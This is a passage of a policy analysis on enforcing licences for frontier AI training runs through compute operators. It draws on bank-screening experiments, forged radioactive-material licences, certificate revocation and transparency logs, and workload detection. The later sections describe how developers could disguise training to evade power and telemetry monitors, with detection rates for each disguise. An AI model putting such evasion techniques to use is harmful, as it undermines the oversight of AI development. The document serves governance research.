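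*Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021) describes 15,563 emailed requests for accounts, sent to roughly 5,000 banks. Because lying to a bank in writing can be a crime, the researchers set up real companies and asked for real accounts. They registered the companies in places that should have signalled different risks: Australia and New Zealand for low risk, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh for corruption, the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles for tax havens, and Pakistan for the financing of terrorism. Some emails also said that the owner wished to remain secret. Banks replied to 22.7% of the requests.

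Under international rules, banks should examine risky customers more closely, but the banks in the experiment hardly did so. Requests for secrecy and links to Pakistan led to more refusals, but the other differences in risk had little effect on whether a bank offered an account or asked for the owner's identity. Nor did it matter whether the company's turnover was $500,000 or $30 million. Before the experiment, 116 scholars of international political economy had predicted much larger effects. *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman's (2024) summary of the published study, suggests that banks follow organisational routines instead of weighing risk and reward for each customer. One such routine may explain why about a third of the replies that asked for documents did not specify that these had to identify the real owner, so a representative's passport would have been enough (ICIJ, *Researchers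 took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions*, 2021).

These results show only how banks replied to emails. A bank that replied might still have asked harder questions before opening an account. Most banks did not reply, and the researchers could not be sure why. They had earlier sent each bank a harmless inquiry, which about 75% ignored, so most of the silence probably had nothing to do with risk.

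In *Testing the Effectiveness of Targeted Financial Sanctions on Russia*, the study closest to a licence check, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2022) borrowed the names of six sanctioned Russian officials, changing only the middle initial, and wrote to law firms, accountants and company-formation firms, but not to banks. The sanctions were named after Sergei Magnitsky, a Russian lawyer who died in a Moscow prison, and an ordinary web search for any of the names immediately brought up the connection. The table gives the results for countries with a Magnitsky law.

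| Response | 2019–20, ordinary name | 2019–20, sanctioned name | May 2022, ordinary name | May 2022, sanctioned name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 75.6% | 77.5% | 68.1% | 84.5% |
| Refusal | 13.0% | 13.6% | 17.3% | 8.6% |
| Willing, with proof of the owner's identity | 6.9% | 4.7% | 7.2% | 3.6% |
| Willing, without such proof | 4.1% | 4.2% | 7.4% | 3.3% |
| Emails sent | 3,552 | 236 | 555 | 579 |

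Before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a sanctioned name made almost no difference to how firms responded, although the figure of 4.2% is based on only ten replies. Afterwards, firms avoided sanctioned names, mostly by not answering, even though the law had not changed. According to UT Austin News' *Sanctions Against Russians Twice as Effective Since Ukraine Invasion* (2023), a sanctioned official needed 14 emails on average to find an anonymous company in 2020 and about twice as many by mid-2022, which could still be sent in an afternoon.

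Firms in countries without a Magnitsky law became wary too. In May 2022, they failed to reply to sanctioned names 14 percentage points more often than to ordinary names, compared with 16 points in countries with the law. Findley and colleagues conclude that the war mattered more than the law, though the law seems to have strengthened the war's effect. If operators behave like these firms, a licensing law might have little effect in its early years and much more after a well-publicised accident, but by then the dangerous model would already exist.

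Many of the firms in these studies are small, and regulators seldom visit them. Amazon and Google are unlikely to be as careless, so the findings are more worrying for small cloud companies and firms that resell compute.

### The cost of false alerts

Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of illicit money that banks intercept, because successful transfers go unreported. Findley and colleagues quote David Lewis, then executive secretary of the Financial Action Task Force, who said in 2019 that the preventive measures expected of banks had a "100% failure rate". Lewis was speaking about money laundering in general, where a bank must judge whether a customer's money is dirty, a harder task than matching names against a sanctions list.

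The waste is easier to estimate. *The 95 Percent Problem*, an industry document from Blueverge, reports that commonly 90–99% of sanctions alerts are false. Blueverge may have an interest in making the problem look large, but simple arithmetic makes such figures plausible.

Suppose a bank processes 10 million payments, of which 100 are prohibited. Its software detects 95% of the prohibited payments and wrongly flags 1% of the permitted ones.

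- Prohibited payments caught: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- Permitted payments flagged: 9,999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 99,999
- Alerts in total: about 100,094

Only about one alert in 1,050 is genuine, even though the software is right 99% of the time. At ten minutes per alert, the review would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about a year's work for ten people. Reviewers would spend nearly all of that time dismissing false alerts, and Osterrieder warns that people in this position can learn to ignore the genuine ones.

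Better software could reduce the burden considerably. Allen and Hatfield, who work at the Federal Reserve, tested large language models on pairs of company names and addresses. Some pairs differed only in form, like "Limited" and "Ltd", while others looked alike but belonged to different parties. Compared with the best fuzzy method, the models produced 92% fewer false alarms and detected 11% more true matches. With the same reduction, the bank in the example above would have about 8,000 false alarms, and one alert in 85 would be genuine.

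The models were also more than 10,000 times slower than fuzzy matching, so Allen and Hatfield suggest using them only for uncertain cases. Their test excluded individuals' names and covered ten countries, all using the Latin alphabet. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (May 2026) described a wider shift towards matching on context, as people do when they identify a friend of a friend by the school he went to.

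A licence check involves far fewer decisions than sanctions screening. Suppose operators receive 200 orders a year for frontier training runs, and 10 of the customers have no licence. With the same error rates, the operators would catch an average of 9.5 of those 10 and wrongly stop about two of the other 190. More than four in five alerts would be correct, and experts could spend days on each.

Missed cases would matter more, however. The bank in the example lets through five of every 100 prohibited payments, which may do little harm. If each of ten unlicensed developers has a 5% chance of getting past the check, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. Whether that is tolerable depends on how dangerous a single unlicensed run would be, and Scher and colleagues disagree with supporters of operators' checks about that danger. Bringing the risk below 5% would require a check that missed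 no more than about one case in 200.

### Customers whom banks would rather not have

A bank can avoid the expense of checking risky customers by refusing to serve them. This is often called de-risking, and it can affect whole countries and lines of business. People who want to send money to relatives in a sanctioned country may then have to use informal networks, which governments find harder to monitor.

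Regulators share the blame when banks turn customers away, because a bank that cannot tell how much checking is enough has good reason to refuse. According to Weinland's newspaper report from a payments conference, *Global banks still suffering from lack of risk appetite*, Je-Yoon Shin, then president of the Financial Action Task Force, conceded that the task force's guidance on how much risk a bank may take was not entirely transparent.

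The experiments provide more direct evidence. Banks were more likely to refuse a company with links to Pakistan, and no more likely to ask for the owner's identity, even though nothing else about the company was suspicious. Similarly, when requests for shell companies used sanctioned Russian names before the war, about 6% of firms switched from asking for identification to not answering. These firms followed the rules with ordinary customers, so the remaining answers came disproportionately from careless firms.

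Like banks, cloud providers might be tempted to turn away legitimate customers. A developer from a country with a little-known licensing office could hold a valid licence and still be refused by every large provider. Some of these developers would end up with the least careful providers, which is the opposite of what a licensing authority would want.

### How far the comparison holds

The greatest advantage of a licence check is that it reverses the burden of proof. A bank serves anyone who does not appear to be on a list, so a sanctioned person can get service by hiding behind a shell company. An operator would refuse any large order from a customer without a licence, which a new shell company would not have. An unlicensed customer would have to forge a licence, borrow the name of a developer that held one, or keep its orders small enough to avoid the check. Banks already do something similar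 on a small scale. OFAC can authorise dealings that its sanctions would otherwise prohibit, and the bank then has to confirm the authorisation.

The small number of suppliers also helps. Anyone can write to hundreds of company-formation firms in a day for free, but few operators can supply 100,000 advanced chips, so a developer that asked them all in turn would attract attention, especially if operators were allowed to tell one another about refusals.

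Neither banks nor operators can easily see what a customer is doing. A payment message names the parties but may reveal little about the purpose. The Wolfsberg Group notes that name screening cannot by itself enforce sanctions that prohibit only certain activities. This became a problem in 2022, when governments wanted to let payments for Russian oil and gas continue. SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments, could not separate energy payments from others, so the European Union left certain banks connected for all payments. Bandyopadhyay and Heywood found that in May and July, payments from sanctioned banks returned to their earlier level, and that over 90% of the money went to a single exempted bank. A licence that allowed a developer to run chatbots but not to train a new model would be hard to enforce for a similar reason. A limit on total chip-hours would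 be much easier to enforce, because operators already measure them.

The US government has more leverage over foreign banks than it would have over foreign data-center operators. A foreign bank needs dollar clearing every day, so the government can hurt it at once by cutting it off. Egan and Heim report that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has proposed using American chips similarly, by selling the most advanced ones only to buyers who accept minimum standards. But a foreign operator that lost access to new chips could keep running the ones it had, and with 100,000 of them it could complete the example run. The threat would still matter to an operator that hoped to grow, though it would matter least to one whose government could supply its own chips. American operators would be subject to US law in any case.

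Money might also influence operators more than it influenced the banks in the experiment. Those banks were answering strangers, and the employee who read the email probably had little to gain from a new account. The U.S. Department of Justice reported that BNP Paribas continued its Cuban business to preserve client relationships, and a frontier developer is much more like one of those clients than like a stranger. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the example run would bring the operator $432 million, and senior executives would probably decide whether to accept a doubtful licence.

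Banks seldom compete with the companies whose payments they handle. But Google, Amazon and Microsoft develop AI models as well as renting out chips, so a strict or slow licence check could delay a rival. The evidence from banking cannot show how often this would happen. The licensing authority could reduce this risk by confirming each licence with a yes or no, which would leave the operator little to interpret.

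A licensing authority could also copy the researchers by placing test orders without a licence. This would work well for orders just above the threshold, which many companies could plausibly place. An unknown company asking for 100,000 chips would arouse suspicion even with convincing papers, so the authority would probably need a real developer to place the largest test orders.

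## Checking that a licence is genuine and still valid

American companies need a licence to buy dangerous amounts of radioactive material, and the seller has to check it before shipping. Government investigators have tested this system three times by posing as customers. Each time, at least one seller accepted a forged or altered licence. Digital signatures would make such forgeries much harder. A cloud provider or data-center operator would still need to check with the licensing authority, because a signature cannot show whether the authority has withdrawn the licence or how much of it the developer has already used.

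### Undercover purchases of radioactive material

Hospitals use radioactive material to treat cancer, but a terrorist could spread it with ordinary explosives in a "dirty bomb". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses buyers, except in states that have agreed to do so themselves. Category 3 quantities start at the smallest amount that could permanently injure someone who handled it. Category 2 starts at ten times and category 1 at a thousand times that smallest amount.

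*Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007) describes a test by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its investigators set up two companies that existed only on paper and sought licences to buy radioactive material. One company applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose examiner phoned with some corrections, and a licence arrived in the post after four weeks. The other applied to a state, but the investigators withdrew when the examiner wanted to see the company's office. They then altered the NRC licence so that it seemed to allow unlimited purchases, and faxed it to two suppliers. Both agreed to sell, and one offered a volume discount. A representative of one supplier explained that the company compared orders with the limit on the customer's own copy and did not contact the NRC. When the NRC heard about the test,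 it suspended this kind of licensing and issued stricter guidance for its examiners.

GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) reports a second test, with three sham companies that had rented empty premises. Officials visited all three and refused licences to two. An official gave the third its licence at the end of the visit without following all of the state's procedures, according to the NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*. The investigators used this licence for one order and an altered copy for another. Each order was in category 3, but together they reached category 2.

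GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes the third test, in which the investigators forged a licence. Two American sellers took their money and shipped category 3 material, which the investigators refused on delivery. A foreign seller asked the state regulator about the licence, although no US rule required this. The regulator recognised the forgery and called the FBI, and the seller lost the sale. This is only one case, but the detection owed little to luck, since a regulator knows which licences it has issued.

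NRC's *Additional requirements for transfer of category 1 and category 2 quantities* (2013) requires sellers to check with the issuer or the NRC's online License Verification System that the licence covers the type, form and quantity of the material. For category 1, they must also confirm the delivery address. GAO did not try to buy category 1 or 2 quantities, so its tests do not show how well the system works. For category 3, the seller may rely on a copy of the licence.

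The NRC agreed that sellers should verify category 3 licences too, but it refused to order this immediately. It argued that GAO had considered the damage from a dirty bomb without considering how likely an attack was. A draft rule failed in March 2024 when the commissioners split two to two. Two years later, GAO found that sellers still did not have to verify these licences and that the NRC had postponed tests of QR codes and digital tokens for its licences. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a June letter to the NRC's chairman, again called for better security features. The duty to verify licences for larger quantities seems safe for now, because NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection* (2026) proposes to relax several other security rules for categories 1 and 2 but leaves verification unchanged.

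An AI licensing authority could easily repeat the NRC's mistake by requiring a proper licence check only for the largest orders. Developers would then have a reason to split a large order into several smaller ones.

### What a digital licence would contain

A digital licence could be a short file. Besides the developer's name, the start and expiry dates and the limit of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the file for the example run might contain:

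- the developer's public key (explained below)
- a number that identifies the run
- the data centers where the run may take place
- any conditions, such as a safety test halfway through.

The authority would then sign the file digitally. It has two keys, which are very long numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Software combines the file with the private key to produce a signature, and anyone can use the public key to test whether the signature matches the file. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly make a signature that passes. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, writes the test like this:

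verify(sign(m, sk), m, pk(sk)) = true

Here m is the file, sk the private key and pk(sk) the public key. If a developer changed 3 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^27, m would no longer match the signature and the test would fail. Signatures would have exposed the altered licences of 2007 and 2016, but only a more careful authority could have stopped the sham companies, because they had obtained genuine licences.

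An operator that deals with many national authorities also has to know whose public keys to trust. Web browsers face the same problem. When a browser connects to a secure website, the site presents a certificate, a signed file that links its name to its public key. Browsers come with a list of trusted certificate authorities, which can vouch for other issuers by signing their keys. An international body could vouch for national AI authorities in the same way. The operator would then go through five steps:

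1. Check the international body's signature on the national authority's key.
2. Check the national authority's signature on the licence.
3. Compare the order with the dates, sites and maximum compute in the licence.
4. Confirm that the customer is the licence holder. A copied licence carries the same valid signature as the original, so the operator sends the customer a random number to sign with the developer's private key. It also carries out the KYC check, in case someone else is using that key.
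5. Ask whether the authority has withdrawn the licence.

The operator can do the first three steps alone, with software that takes a fraction of a second. The last step has proved much harder in web security.

### How an operator would learn of a withdrawal

Certificate authorities publish revocation lists, which are signed lists of certificates they have withdrawn early. These can be out of date, because a new list may take days to appear, according to *Shaping a Quantum-Resistant Future* (2026). They have also been too large for browsers to download routinely. Mozilla's *CRLite* describes how Firefox compresses all revocations so that users need only about 300 kilobytes of updates a day.

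In an online status check, the browser sends the issuer a query about one certificate and receives the response "good", "revoked" or "unknown". If no response arrives, most browsers connect anyway, as *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) points out, so an attacker who can block the query can keep using a revoked certificate. The query also reveals to the issuer which website somebody is visiting. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, ended its status service in August 2025, mainly because of this privacy risk. The service had handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak that year, according to Aas (2025) in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*. The industry's rule-making forum had already voted in 2023 to make status checks optional and revocation lists compulsory, according to Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP*.

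Issuers can also make certificates expire so soon that they seldom need to revoke them. Let's Encrypt, which describes revocation as unreliable in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, offers certificates that last 160 hours. Its standard certificates last 90 days, but industry rules will limit all certificates to 47 days from March 2029.

With 160-hour licences, the example run would need 14 licences in a row. If the authority decided to end the run just after issuing one, the developer could still perform 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 8% of the licensed total. But the authority would have to be very dependable, because a late renewal would stop a lawful run.

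Revocation is technically difficult mostly because the web is so large. An AI authority might issue only a few hundred licences a year, so a complete list of withdrawals would fit on a page. *How to design a Public Key Infrastructure* (2024), a paper on a planned central bank digital currency, suggests that a system with few certificates could notify everyone who checks them. An AI authority could do this by telephoning every large operator.

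Issuers can be slow to revoke even in a small system, though. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) examined 675,000 certificates that remained valid after the website's owner had let the domain name lapse. Issuers almost never revoked them before they expired. AI licences could likewise stay valid after a developer went bankrupt or changed owners, unless the authority assigned staff to look for such cases.

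### Public logs of issued licences

A signature proves that the authority's key signed a licence, but not that the authority should have granted it. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. This led to Certificate Transparency, a system in which independent organisations keep public logs of certificates. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with signed receipts from at least two logs.

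Each log combines its entries into a single short fingerprint. If the log's operator later removed or changed an entry, the old and new fingerprints would be inconsistent, and anyone monitoring the log could prove the tampering. Rogue certificates found in the logs were part of the evidence against Symantec, a former certificate authority.

A log helps only if somebody reads it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for an internet address belonging to Cloudflare, a large network company, without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said they were for internal testing. Cloudflare admits in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that it did not react until September 2025, although all twelve had appeared in public logs. Cloudflare runs a log itself and sells monitoring to others, but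 its own alerts did not cover this type of certificate, and it had too many names to review them all by hand. After Cloudflare raised the alarm, Microsoft blocked the certificates in about nine hours, and Fina revoked the last of them the next morning.

Governments and rival developers would have strong reasons to read a log of AI licences, and one person could read all of it. Readers might discover that an authority had licensed its own country's leading developer for an unusually large run. The log could show the developer's name and the maximum compute but omit the exact sites, because this information could help a thief or saboteur.

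Whoever runs a log can also cheat, by issuing a receipt and never adding the entry, or by showing different versions of the log to different readers. Treitz used software to prove which designs would always identify the culprit. The basic system does so only if the log is run honestly. Google's auditing system removes this requirement by collecting receipts from volunteers who use its Chrome browser and checking them against the logs. An academic proposal for users to compare the fingerprints they have seen does not remove it. AI operators would already hold the receipts for their customers' licences, so they could easily send them to an auditor.

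### One licence, two operators

A developer can exceed the compute limit of even a genuine, current and properly logged licence by using it twice. For example, a developer with a licence for 3 × 10^26 FLOP could ask two operators for 2 × 10^26 each, for a total of 4 × 10^26.

| Step | Operators check separately | Operators use a shared register |
|---|---|---|
| First order: 2 × 10^26 | Below the limit, so the operator accepts | Register has 3 × 10^26 left, so the operator accepts; 1 × 10^26 remains |
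| Second order: 2 × 10^26 | Below the limit, so the operator accepts | Only 1 × 10^26 left, so the operator refuses or offers half |
| Total allocated | 4 × 10^26, a third too much | 2 × 10^26, or 3 × 10^26 if the developer accepts half |

GAO's investigators exploited the same gap in 2016, when neither seller knew about the other's order.

The register has to check the balance and deduct the order in a single step. If both operators could look up the balance before the register deducted either order, both would see 3 × 10^26 and accept. The register should deduct the compute when the operator allocates the chips, since the end of the run would be too late. The operator would return any unused compute to the balance afterwards.

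Everyone would also need to use the same rule for converting chip-hours into FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 2 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 139 million chip-hours on H100s. If the developer persuaded both operators to assume 30%, each order would count as only 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the register would approve both. Deducting chip-hours at a fixed rate for each type of chip would prevent this.

The NRC's system does not deduct purchases automatically. Officials told GAO that the licences were too complex for a program to work out how much more material each holder could buy. An AI licence should be easier to track because it has one main limit and a developer cannot return used compute. But the register would hold commercially valuable information about who was buying how much compute from whom, so operators should see only whether their own customer's order fits within the licence. The register would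 also miss runs by developers that never applied for a licence.

### When the operator cannot be sure

Some failures will leave an operator unsure whether to supply compute. At $2 per chip-hour, stopping the example run would waste up to $4.8 million a day in idle chips. Letting it continue would add about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day, just over 1% of the licensed total. Either mistake is therefore tolerable for a day, but a month's stoppage would waste up to $144 million, and another month of training would add about a third of the licensed compute. Under a stricter regime such as the MIRI draft's, letting the run continue for even a day would be too long, because that day's compute would exceed the draft's ceiling for an entire run.

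A thief with a developer's private key would still have to pass the KYC check, and the developer might notice compute missing from its balance. The operator should refuse new orders under that key but let the developer's existing run continue once it has confirmed, in person if necessary, who is running it. Theft of the licensing authority's key is much worse because the thief could sign a licence for any run. Operators should then stop accepting new licences from that authority until it has replaced the key, even though this would delay honest applicants by days or weeks. They should let runs continue if their licences were in the register before the theft.

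**A compromised or captured issuer.** A government might pressure its licensing authority to approve a favoured developer that had failed a safety test. The licence would carry a valid signature, so the operator would have no technical reason to suspect it. By default, the operator should honour the licence until the international body suspends the authority. A dangerous run could continue in the meantime, but if operators chose which governments to trust, a developer's access to compute would depend on the operators' politics. Requiring several signatures would reduce the risk. If five of seven governments had to sign, someone would have to capture five of them to obtain an improper licence, but any three could block a proper one.

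**An unreachable register.** If neither the verification system nor the issuer can be reached in an emergency, the NRC lets a seller of radioactive material accept the buyer's written statement that it has a licence, with the licence number and expiry date. The seller must confirm the licence by the end of the next business day. This is riskier than it would be for compute, because the seller may be unable to get the material back, whereas an operator can switch compute off. Still, developers plan frontier runs months ahead, so new orders should wait until the register can be reached. Runs in progress could continue for perhaps three days after the last successful check, which would add about 10^25 FLOP. Without a firm deadline, a developer that expected to lose its licence would gain from an attack on the register, which is the same weakness that browsers' status checks have.

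If an operator receives notice in mid-run that a licence has been withdrawn, it should stop the run unless the authority grants a grace period. It should first check the authority's signature, because a rival could forge a notice to halt the run. Developers save their progress regularly during training, so the operator can pause the job and resume it if an appeal succeeds, though the developer would lose time and perhaps its place on the cluster. The authority should allow no grace period if it fears that the model is dangerous, but if it has withdrawn the licence over an unpaid fee, a week's grace would add only 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP and might save a lawful run.

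A developer paused on day 72 of the example run would already have a model trained with 80% of its planned compute, and could take it to a careless operator for the remaining 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The authority may therefore want the operator to keep the saved model from leaving the data center during the appeal. That amounts to holding the developer's property, so the law would have to allow it explicitly.

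One authority might confirm a licence while another declares it invalid. On the web, for example, Microsoft's software accepted certificates from the certificate authority Fina, but Apple, Android, Chrome and Firefox did not by default. If operators followed the stricter authority, any government could veto a foreign competitor's run. If they followed the more lenient one, developers could seek licences from the weakest regulator. A treaty could avoid most of these disputes by making a single authority responsible for each licence. In the remaining disputes, a developer's new order should wait for the international body's decision. A run in progress should continue for a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, unless the objection concerned immediate danger. Two weeks would add 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about a sixth of the licensed total, so the international body would have to decide faster than such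 bodies usually do.

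## What an operator can tell about a customer's workload

An operator will ask for a licence only if it realises that a customer needs one. Cloud providers can reliably measure how much compute a customer has rented, but they are less certain what the customer does with it because they don't normally look at code or data. In experiments published in 2026, detectors distinguished ordinary training from other work with 97–98% accuracy, but they missed some disguised training, and all the tests were far smaller than a frontier run. A rule based on the size of a customer's cluster would be harder to evade than one based on what the cluster is used for, but it would also cover many companies that only run chatbots.

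### What the operator sees

Without reading any code, a cloud provider can know:

- how large the contract is and how long it lasts
- how many chips the customer has, and of which type
- how many hours it has billed
- how much power the machines draw
- how much data passes between machines, and between the cluster and the internet
- how busy each chip's processor and memory are, according to counters on the chip.

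Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers in late 2023 and early 2024 and concluded that many already collect the technical data to keep their services running well. A customer can influence the last three signals by changing how its software runs, though this would probably slow the software down. Providers cannot see what the customer runs with a competitor.

### How kinds of work differ

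In pre-training, the first stage of training, thousands of chips each process a part of the data, then exchange results to update the model together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) draws on published measurements in which this cycle repeats about once a second and power use falls by roughly 30% during the exchange. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier run to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy and to send little traffic to or from the internet.

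Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, has a similar cycle but usually uses much less data and fewer chips. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a collection of power recordings, shows power dropping sharply whenever the system saves its progress. Continuous serving has no such drops, although its power also swings as groups of requests start and finish. For each request, the model reads the prompt in a short burst of computation, then writes its answer piece by piece. A public chatbot also exchanges data constantly with users outside the data center.

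Reinforcement learning blurs these differences. The model writes many answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training then makes the better answers more likely. Writing the answers is the same kind of work as serving users, and developers often use the same software for both. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides the computation into three parts:

total FLOP = generation + weight updates + scoring

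Generation's share of the computation depends on how much of the generated text the model learns from. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) points out that learning from a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as only processing it. Leaving scoring aside, generation is therefore about a quarter of the total if the model learns from everything it writes, and about two-thirds if it learns from only a sixth.

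Measurements of running time vary just as much. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), generation took 49–58% of each training step in a test with a 32-billion-parameter model. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generation can take 70% of the computing resources when answers are long. But in *TRACE* (2026), weight updates took 66.5–75.4% of the runtime. An operator therefore cannot look for one typical mixture of generation and weight updates.

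*ReFlow* (2026) notes that recent systems increasingly run generation and weight updates side by side on separate resources. Suppose the example run were reinforcement learning, with 60,000 chips generating answers and 40,000 updating the model. An operator that recognised only the second group as training would count 1.2 × 10^26 of the 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The operator might identify the first group as part of the training run because it has no outside users and regularly receives new weights from the second. However, a company that uses a model to process its own documents has no outside users either.

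*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and serving may become so similar that regulators can no longer rely on the distinction. Either way, a licence would have to specify whether the compute used to generate text counts towards the FLOP limit. If that compute didn't count, a developer could do much of its reinforcement learning outside the licence.

### Experiments in recognising training

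Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that providers could probably recognise large-scale pre-training and serving. In research they cited, detectors identified which of ten model designs an AI job used with 95% accuracy, on an MIT dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. But researchers had mostly run the jobs in such studies themselves, with standard software and few hardware set-ups. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if it meant reporting innocent customers to a regulator.

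*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treated deliberate disguise as a more serious problem, suggesting that a determined developer could make training resemble serving by accepting a slowdown of around 20%. The 2026 experiments tested a range of disguises, and most were easier to detect, or slowed training more, than the paper suggested.

Rahman and Tajdari read nine counters on each chip once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Over five rounds, they invented ways to disguise workloads and retrained a detector to recognise them. To test the detector on unfamiliar disguises, they left each kind out of the training data in turn. It performed worst on disguises designed with knowledge of how an earlier detector worked, so a provider would have good reason to keep the details of its own detector secret.

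Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide. The detector caught at least 99.6% of those runs, partly because chips that train a model together have to exchange data. This is encouraging, since nobody can train a frontier model on one chip, but the largest machines in the experiment had eight chips, and the example run uses 100,000.

Chip counters are trustworthy only if the party being inspected doesn't control them. A cloud customer normally doesn't, but a developer with its own data center does, and could report false readings to an inspector. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) therefore clamped a probe around a chip's power cables. The methods they tested for disguising a workload reduced training speed by 28–69%.

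Both detectors learned from labelled examples of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead recorded the work that a customer had declared and treated anything different as suspicious. This method needs no examples of training or of ways to disguise it, but the recordings must include all of the declared work and nothing else. If some declared work is missing, the monitor raises constant alarms, which the operator will at least notice, but if hidden training gets into the recordings, the monitor can stop working without any sign of a problem. The operator would have to supervise the recording closely, and probably repeat it whenever the customer changed its service.

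Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip. At that rate, separate monitors on 100,000 chips would raise over 11,000 false alarms an hour. An operator would have to combine the signals and respond only when many chips showed suspicious activity together, as they would in a large training run.

An operator could use one meter for the whole building instead of fitting a probe to every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated such a meter, taking at least two readings a second, and searched the readings for the regular rhythm of training. Some ordinary work, such as processing a large batch of documents, may have a similar rhythm and cause false alarms. In a test with a very small model, the most successful method of disguising training increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93%. If the same were true of the example run, a developer would need another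 200 million chip-hours, which would cost about $400 million at $2 per chip-hour. The larger order would also make the developer easier to notice.

A provider can use network records to learn which chips belong to the same job, and so how large each job is, without needing the customer's code. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, did this on a commercial training platform to find the causes of slowdowns. Their software groups chips that exchange data. All the jobs in their test were training jobs, so the result does not show that network records can separate training from serving.

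| Experiment | Data | What the detector had to tell apart | Ordinary work | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | One minute of network records from 2,880 chips | Which chips shared a job | Found all 19 jobs | Not tested |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | Training or other work | 98.2% accuracy | 92.2% accuracy on average for unfamiliar disguises; 43–87% for the hardest |
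| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1,610 five-second recordings from one H200 chip | Training, serving or non-AI work | 97% accuracy | Detected 48–88% of the hardest unfamiliar disguise, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 chip | Declared work or anything else | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | Found all 188 hidden episodes |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power data for a data center | Training or serving | Detected at least 96% of training, with 1% false alarms | Detected 87% of runs within a day for the best disguise |

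The workloads listed for the 2026 experiments do not include reinforcement learning of language models. The accuracy figures therefore apply to the stages of training that are easiest to recognise, and accuracy may be lower for the other stages.

### Counting the FLOP

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating FLOP from billing records and hardware measurements. The operator knows the chip-hours, so the uncertainty comes from how fast the chips worked, which number format they used, and how many of them worked on the same job. The table shows how each additional fact narrows the estimate for the example cluster of 100,000 chips over 90 days.

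| What the operator knows | Smallest possible training run | Largest possible training run |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chip-hours | 0 | 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP |
| The chips used 16-bit numbers | 0 | 7.8 × 10^26 |
| They also all worked on one training run, at 30–50% utilisation | 2.3 × 10^26 | 3.9 × 10^26 |
| Counters narrow the utilisation to 38–42% | 3.0 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^26 |
| Only 60,000 chips worked on the run, at 30–50% utilisation | 1.4 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^26 |

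The minimum in the first two rows is zero because the customer may have spent the whole time serving users. The maximum assumes that every chip ran at peak speed throughout, or at twice that speed with 8-bit numbers. No real run would achieve either.

Once the operator knows that all the chips worked on one training run, it can estimate the run's compute to within about 25% either way, assuming typical utilisation. The margin would fall to about 5% if counters were as precise as assumed in the fourth row. Either margin is small enough to show that the run passed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. But with a 25% margin, an operator could not tell whether a developer licensed for 3 × 10^26 FLOP had exceeded its limit by 10%. This is another reason to set the limit in chip-hours.

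To save memory, developers often have chips repeat calculations, so the hardware performs more operations than the model strictly requires. Even with better counters, a licence would need to specify which of the two numbers it limits. Operators can measure the operations that chips perform, but they couldn't work out how many the model required without details that only the developer has.

A colocation landlord might have to estimate computation from electricity use, which is much less precise. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much energy Nvidia's A100 chips use per operation. That amount varies with the number format and even with the numbers being multiplied. A chip can therefore do extra work without using more energy than its declared work could plausibly require.

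In the calculated worst case, a power meter could miss hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster format. The calculation assumes that the inspector can confirm the declared work and its format, which a landlord normally couldn't. In a practical demonstration, the hidden work reached as much as 41% of the chip's capacity.

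With all the additional checks and assumptions that Kimpson and colleagues considered, the limit fell to 5.9%. One of those checks requires knowing the chip's true clock speed, which no available method provides reliably. Even 5.9% of the example cluster's capacity would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, over four times the European threshold. However, Kimpson and colleagues do not extend their results from single chips to whole data centers. A landlord's meter readings could support an investigation but could not replace a cloud provider's billing records.

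### What a customer could prove

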